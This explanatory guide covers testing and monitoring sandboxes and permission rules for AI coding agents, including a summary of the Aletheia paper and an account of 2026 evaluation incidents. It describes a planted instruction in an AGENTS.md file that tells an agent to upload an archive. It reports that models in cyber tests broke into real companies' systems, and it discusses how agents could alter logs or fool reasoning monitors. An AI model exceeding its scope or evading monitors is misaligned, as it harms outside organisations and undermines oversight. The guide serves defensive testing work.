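A restriction that passes a test on one container image may fail on another. GitLab's default image runs as the root user, but its hardened image runs as an ordinary account, so its sandbox works only if the runner's host lets ordinary accounts create namespaces. An organisation that switches to the hardened image to improve security could lose the sandbox if nobody has configured the host to allow this.

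GitLab lists some questions that its users get wrong, such as whether an entry on the denylist overrides a recommended domain. A good test of such a question uses a case where the result depends on the answer. For this question, the operator could put a harmless recommended domain on the denylist and request it. *verification testing*, a set of test scripts for agents behind a network filter, uses the same method for exceptions. The tester has the agent request a site that is in a blocked category but on the list of exceptions. The request should succeed, and the filter's traffic log should record the action as "Allow". Each script states the expected result, the evidence to keep and the pass criterion in advance, so the tester can't reinterpret an awkward result as a pass.

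### Testing overlapping protections separately

The deny rule and the sandbox both protect `secrets` from a shell command that names a file there. If Ines turns one off and the read still fails, she knows the other works. But if she tests only with both on, either could be broken without her noticing. The full comparison has four conditions: both on, only the deny rule on, only the sandbox on, and both off.

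Claude Code copies paths from permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so removing the deny rule may also remove the sandbox's protection. To test the sandbox alone, Ines has to list the folder in the sandbox's own settings before she removes the rule.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in a test with a different purpose. Its tool checks whether a coding task needs the permissions that the instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md` would require. In the paper's example, the user wants the agent to rename a function, but a malicious instruction file contains an instruction to upload an archive first. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the destination.

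Aletheia runs the task once with all the permissions and once with each one removed, making n + 1 runs for n permissions, or four in this example. Every run starts from the same copy of the project, with the same instructions and limits. Aletheia then applies the same functional tests to the resulting code. It marks a permission as unnecessary if the code passes with and without it, and if removing it actually reduced what the agent could do:

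Pass(full run) and Pass(restricted run) and A(restricted) ⊊ A(full)

Here A is the set of operations that a configuration allows, and the last condition means that the restricted set is strictly smaller. Suppose a file lists permission to read the archive and permission to read the whole folder that contains it. Deleting the archive permission changes nothing, because the folder permission still covers the archive, so a successful run doesn't show whether the agent needed access to the archive. Ines's comparison needs the equivalent condition, because turning a setting off is a control only if it makes the forbidden action possible.

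Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and 3 of the 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. Every test used the same model and the same task, renaming one function. That task needs almost no access, so nearly any access a malicious file called for would have been unnecessary. The low false-alarm rate is more surprising, because real instruction files often call for access that a rename doesn't need. The paper doesn't explain this, but the basic permissions given to every run may have covered most of those requests. With only 85 harmless files, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 per cent.

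The comparison also has limits that apply to Ines's tests. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent may have failed for another reason. If two permissions can substitute for each other, removing either one alone may do no harm, but removing both might. Shi and colleagues state that their reasoning assumes a sandbox that enforces its configuration, so Aletheia can help an operator decide which permissions to withdraw but can't confirm that the withdrawal took effect.

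### Choosing combinations

A restriction can hold in one kind of session and fail in another. Suppose a company's staff launch an agent in four ways, on three operating systems, in three permission modes, and use both main agents and subagents. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. Testing every combination with ten probes, once with the restrictions on and once with them off, would take 1,440 runs.

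Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values appear together at least once. Each of the twelve combinations of launch method and operating system needs its own test, so twelve is the minimum. In this case, twelve tests are also enough to cover every other pair.

| Test | Launch | System | Mode | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terminal | macOS | Manual | Main |
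| 2 | Terminal | Linux | Auto | Subagent |
| 3 | Terminal | Windows | `dontAsk` | Main |
| 4 | Editor | macOS | Auto | Subagent |
| 5 | Editor | Linux | `dontAsk` | Main |
| 6 | Editor | Windows | Manual | Subagent |
| 7 | Script | macOS | `dontAsk` | Subagent |
| 8 | Script | Linux | Manual | Main |
| 9 | Script | Windows | Auto | Main |
| 10 | Background | macOS | Manual | Subagent |
| 11 | Background | Linux | Auto | Main |
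| 12 | Background | Windows | `dontAsk` | Subagent |

The ten probes now take 240 runs. They will reveal any fault that depends on one or two of these values, as long as it occurs every time those values do. Many known faults are like that. For example, Cursor's allowlist did nothing in one mode, and Claude Code doesn't report an invalid settings file when a script launches the session.

The twelve tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three factors have particular values. The four factors have 102 possible combinations of three values, and the tests include 48 of them. Covering all 102 would take at least 36 tests, because launch method, system and mode alone have 36 combinations.

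The expected result can differ between tests. For example, Claude Code has no sandbox on Windows outside WSL2, so a test there passes if a session that requires the sandbox refuses to start. If a combination can't occur, the operator has to drop it and make sure the remaining tests still cover its other pairs.

Ines doesn't need pairwise testing because she can completely test her two kinds of session, her own on a Mac and the overnight job in a container. Pairwise testing is for organisations that can't test every combination. They should also test any combination that handles especially sensitive data, even if it isn't in the table.

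### Testing again after an update

The results apply to the versions that Ines tested. Anthropic's guide to permissions lists many changes in how Claude Code interprets existing rules, and the version in which each took effect. The table gives a few of them.

| Version | Change | Probe that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.228 | A `Read` denial also stops the Write tool from creating files at that path | Create a file in `secrets` with the Write tool |
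| 2.1.246 | After the user moves a session to another folder, that folder's settings apply immediately | Move the session, then repeat a read that the new folder's rules forbid |
| 2.1.268 | A denial written with a path through a linked folder also covers the folder's real location | Read a dummy file by its real path |
| 2.1.268 | A denial of the page-fetching tool no longer blocks reading artifacts, which are pages that Claude Code publishes on claude.ai | Read a harmless artifact |
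| 2.1.269 | Claude Code checks the files that the `tee` command writes | Use `tee` to write to a folder that an `Edit` rule protects |

Most of these changes made a rule stricter, but the artifact change loosened one. Before version 2.1.268, denying the page-fetching tool also blocked artifact reads. An operator with that rule lost the block on artifact reads by updating, even though the settings file had not changed.

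If each update has a 1 in 50 chance of changing one of Ines's ten results, the chance that at least one result changes over 30 updates is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent. She can have the script that starts the overnight job compare the installed version with the version that last passed her test, and stop if they differ.

Developers can run tests of this kind before they release an update. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) observed that a program's own tests usually run with settings chosen for the test. They adapted thousands of existing tests from five cloud systems to use the values an operator planned to deploy. An adapted test can fail because a new value breaks the code that uses it, even if the value looks valid.

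The developers of an agent framework could do the same by running their permission tests with a customer's settings file. To catch a fault like Kimi's, a test would have to start the whole program from that file and then attempt a forbidden call. An operator can run much the same test from outside with a scripted stand-in, without needing the source code.

Some updates affect only part of the test. Changing the model shouldn't alter how the harness applies a deny rule, so Ines can keep those results if the harness version and settings stay the same. But she needs to repeat any test that depends on a model's judgement, including tests of written instructions and of auto mode's classifier. After an operating-system update, she should run the sandbox probes first, because a new security policy can stop the sandbox from starting, as Ubuntu's did.

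## Checking restrictions while the agent runs

Suppose all ten of Ines's probes gave the expected results on Monday. On Tuesday her hosting company moves the overnight job to a new host with an attached backup disk that holds a copy of `secrets`. On Wednesday Tomás rebuilds the container image and includes an MCP server that can read files. On Thursday he adds a subagent with its own list of tools. Ines's settings file hasn't changed all week, but her test no longer covers every way the agent could reach the secrets.

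Repeating the probes at each launch would catch some of these changes, if she adds probes for the new routes. It wouldn't catch changes made during a session, such as an approval that adds a domain to the sandbox's permitted list. She needs records of what the agent does as it works to catch those.

### Evaluations with an open internet connection

In July 2026, four AI companies learned that some of their cybersecurity tests lacked a network restriction they relied on. A contractor, Irregular, had built the tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines could reach the internet, and in a few runs the models gained unauthorised access to real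 organisations' systems.

Anthropic says that neither company knew about the connection. It attributes the fault to both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Irregular could have found a misconfiguration by comparing the machines with its own plan, but if the two companies had different plans, the machines might have passed that comparison. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular describes internet access as "unintentionally made available" but also promises clearer documentation of each exercise to prevent misunderstandings. In either case, one attempt to connect to the internet from an affected machine would have exposed the problem.

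The other three companies found out from Irregular. OpenAI (2026) gives the date as 29 July. Meta's statement appears in Griffin and Metz's Bloomberg report, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Google's appears in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which relays a report from the Wall Street Journal.

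| Company | Earliest affected run disclosed | How the company found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 | It began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | No date given | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | No date given | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular told it at the end of July | 18 September, after the Journal asked |

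Google said it had considered disclosure unnecessary because its model did no harm and stopped each time it recognised a real company. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that a single contractor's fault became public on four different days, which made it look as if models were escaping at an accelerating rate. Irregular also attributes all the disclosures to one issue, though The Record notes that Irregular's account examines only one of the three incidents Anthropic first described.

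Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed a separate case in which models escaped from a sealed test environment. It searched 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic at first dated the earliest incidents to April, but later reported that it had missed a set of transcripts containing the January incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

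Anthropic says it could have caught the fault earlier by validating every internet path before the evaluations began, by monitoring the logs in real time, or by reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It says in a second post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

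Sampling transcripts was unlikely to reveal the problem. Only six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one. Reviewers would need to read about 39 per cent of the transcripts, or some 55,000, for a 95 per cent chance. Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. But the connection was open whether or not a model misused it, so a test connection before each run would have taken less work and been far more likely to reveal the problem.

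Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to verify the sandbox before every evaluation and, by default, to block all outside connections except to the model's own service. Partners should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents tend to look elsewhere when their target is offline. During the run, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end the exercise if the model goes out of scope. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to leave the environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, and alerts a person.

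The guidance also changes how prompts describe limits. If someone has left a connection open, the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and can lead the model to misinterpret what it finds. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense in that case. Neither sentence blocks access, so the better wording doesn't replace a closed network.

Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system, so counting only harmful incidents would understate how often restrictions fail. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary guidance for training and evaluating highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the guidance defines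 a "near-miss" as an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An open connection in a supposedly sealed test seems to fit that definition even if no model uses it.

### What the fault did to the results

This kind of evaluation is supposed to measure how often a model can complete an attack inside a closed network. With internet access, a model might raise its score by looking up a technique or lower it by spending turns on irrelevant systems, so even runs that harmed nobody could have produced misleading scores.

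Suppose a model solves 300 of 1,000 exercises, and a network log shows that it used the internet in 40 of them, including 30 that it solved. With the network closed, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of those 40. Its score would have been between 27 and 31 per cent, assuming the other 960 runs came out the same. Without the log, the evaluator couldn't work out this range, because they wouldn't know which runs had used the internet. Neither Anthropic's July report nor OpenAI's disclosure gives corrected scores.

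The problem can be worse for comparisons between models. Irregular usually tests a new model alongside an older one as a baseline. If the new model uses the open connection more often, part of the difference between their scores may come from the connection.

The false statement in the prompt also made the models' conduct harder to interpret. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims, since they relied on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. In reruns from points within one transcript, making it clearer that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only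 when the evidence was unambiguous. The prompt therefore probably doesn't fully explain the models' conduct, but with a true prompt and a closed network, Anthropic would have needed much less of this investigation.

### Records to keep during a session

The table compares five ways for an operator to monitor a restriction. An agent that can edit a record can remove the evidence of a breach, even by accident while tidying up files.

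| Instrument | Who writes the record? | Could the agent alter it? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of permission decisions | The harness | Yes, if the agent's commands can write to the log file, but not a copy already on another machine | What a program does once the harness has let it start |
| Network log at the boundary | A proxy or firewall outside the sandbox | Only by gaining control of the proxy, the firewall or the log's storage | Connections by another path, and usually the contents of encrypted ones |
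| Operating-system audit record | The kernel and its audit service | Normally only with administrator rights | Copies of the data on other machines, and events lost under heavy load |
| Planted marker | The system that detects contact with the marker | Not if that system is out of its reach, though the agent may recognise the marker and avoid it | Every forbidden action that doesn't touch the marker |
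| Scheduled probe | The script that runs the probe | Yes, if it can edit the script or the results | Faults between probes, and routes that the script doesn't try |

Ines can protect the harness's log by sending each entry to another machine as soon as the harness writes it.

A network log is easiest to interpret when the permitted traffic is simple. Irregular says that logs of cyber evaluations are hard to monitor because they naturally contain suspicious activity, so existing tools flag much of what a model is supposed to do. This makes it difficult to judge the agent's commands, but it matters much less when checking which addresses the agent connects to. If the environment should connect only to the model's service, any connection to another public address is a fault, whatever the model was trying to do.

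If an evaluation needs the internet, the monitor has to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones. OpenAI describes a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access for an evaluation that began on 25 July, and some models went beyond the intended scope. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Three days is a long time for an agent to be out of bounds, though far shorter than the roughly six months that Irregular's fault went unnoticed after the earliest known incident.

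To check file restrictions, Ines can have Linux's audit service record every attempt to open a file in `secrets`, including attempts by the test suite. She should run the agent under its own account, because otherwise she can't easily distinguish its reads from her editor's or backup program's. She also needs to check the count of lost events, since the service can discard records that arrive faster than it can store them. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the audit service has to run there too, because the host's service doesn't record individual file reads inside the virtual machine.

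A planted marker, often called a canary, is something that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. Ines could put a fake database login in `secrets` and set up the database server to alert her if anyone uses it. She would then learn that the login had got out, even if the agent found it on the backup disk she had forgotten. An agent that read the login but didn't use it wouldn't trigger the alert, so she would still need the audit record. She should also use the login once herself to check that the alert reaches her.

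The agencies' guidance recommends using canaries to detect agents operating outside their intended bounds, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. It also advises operators to test their monitors by trying to defeat them, and to have a shutdown policy in case a monitor stops working. Such a policy applies the idea of failing closed to monitoring. If Ines lets the agent run overnight only because she is recording its connections, the job should stop when the recording stops.

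Scheduled probes find faults that no agent has yet run into. If Ines's script probes the restriction every six hours, a lasting fault that starts at a random time will go unnoticed for three hours on average and six at most. A fault that lasts an hour has a one-in-six chance of coinciding with a probe. Each probe still needs its control, and a probe run in a new session won't reveal an approval that applies only to the agent's current session.

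The systems that an agent contacts also keep their own logs. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says the agencies' guidance names four layers to monitor (model, harness, host and network) but leaves out accounts and access tokens. Mitiga has an interest in finding such gaps, but monitoring accounts and tokens is sound advice. Ines's database server records each login and can record each change. The agent can't edit those records without rights on the server, and they will still exist even if every log on the agent's own machine fails.

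Having a second model read the agent's reasoning gives less independent evidence. Anthropic tested several monitors on transcripts of its three original incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but one type that reviews reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A firewall would have logged the connections however either model classified the environment.

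### Why an empty denial log is ambiguous

Suppose Ines looks through 30 nights of permission logs and finds no denials for `secrets`. That could mean that the agent never tried to read the folder, that her rule didn't load or didn't cover the route the agent took, or that the log export failed.

She can resolve some of this by deliberately triggering a denial each night. Before the real job starts, her launch script could run a short session with the same settings, in which a scripted stand-in for the model asks to read a dummy file in `secrets`. The log should then contain 30 denials. If one is missing, either the rule or the log failed, and she knows which night to investigate.

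The number of permitted calls also helps show whether the log is complete. If the agent normally makes about 400 tool calls a night and the log contains 12, the harness may have stopped logging early, or the job may have crashed. If all 30 planned denials are there, the number of calls looks normal, and the audit record shows no other attempts to open files in `secrets`, Ines has good reason to think the agent left that folder alone, although these checks don't cover copies kept elsewhere.

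### Evidence for other people

Suppose a business customer asks Ines to prove that her agent can't read the customer's records. The customer can't watch her machine and has no particular reason to trust a log she could have edited.

Ines could give the customer a configuration record for each run, digitally signed with a key that the agent can't reach. The record would list the versions of the harness and container image, the effective settings, the network rules and the time. The customer could use the signature to check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it was accurate when Ines signed it. For example, Irregular could have put a valid signature on a record of its test environment that listed "no internet access". A signed probe result would have been more useful, because it would have recorded that a connection succeeded.

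Such records would also help when someone discovers a fault months later. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" that lets a client check whether its runs used a faulty configuration. The clients in this case depended on what Irregular told them. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined on 7 August to say whether other clients were affected. With a reliable record for each run, Anthropic could have looked up the affected runs instead of searching transcripts for signs of internet access.

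Hardware attestation gives outsiders evidence that doesn't depend entirely on the operator's word. It uses a security chip, or a protected part of the processor, to report which software a machine has loaded. In a common version, the machine computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece of software before running it. The chip then combines that hash with the value already in one of its registers:

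new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece of software)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing any piece of software, or the order in which the pieces load, changes the final value. To check the machine, the customer sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register's value. The random number prevents Ines from reusing an old answer. The customer then compares the register's value with the one the approved software should produce.

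If the chip is genuine and its key is secure, a match shows that the machine loaded that exact software. It doesn't show whether the software has bugs or what the agent did, and it doesn't cover equipment outside the machine. It also doesn't show which settings the harness read later, unless the measurements include the settings file. Attestation might not have caught Irregular's fault. If the fault was in a separate gateway, the test machine's measurements would have been correct. If it was in the machine's own image, the expected value would probably have come from the same faulty image.

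An outside auditor can ask whether the configuration was right, and may want a common scale for comparing sandboxes. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a commentary by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a taxonomy from March 2026 that rates the strength of a sandbox's seven layers from 0 to 4 each. A limit that a program can ignore scores 1, and one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. One of the layers is observability and audit. A high score for a product's design doesn't show that a particular customer's sandbox started on a given run, so the auditor would still need probe results and logs from the real system.

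An auditor's findings also depend on its access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts its first search had missed, so the investigation was useful even before METR reported anything.
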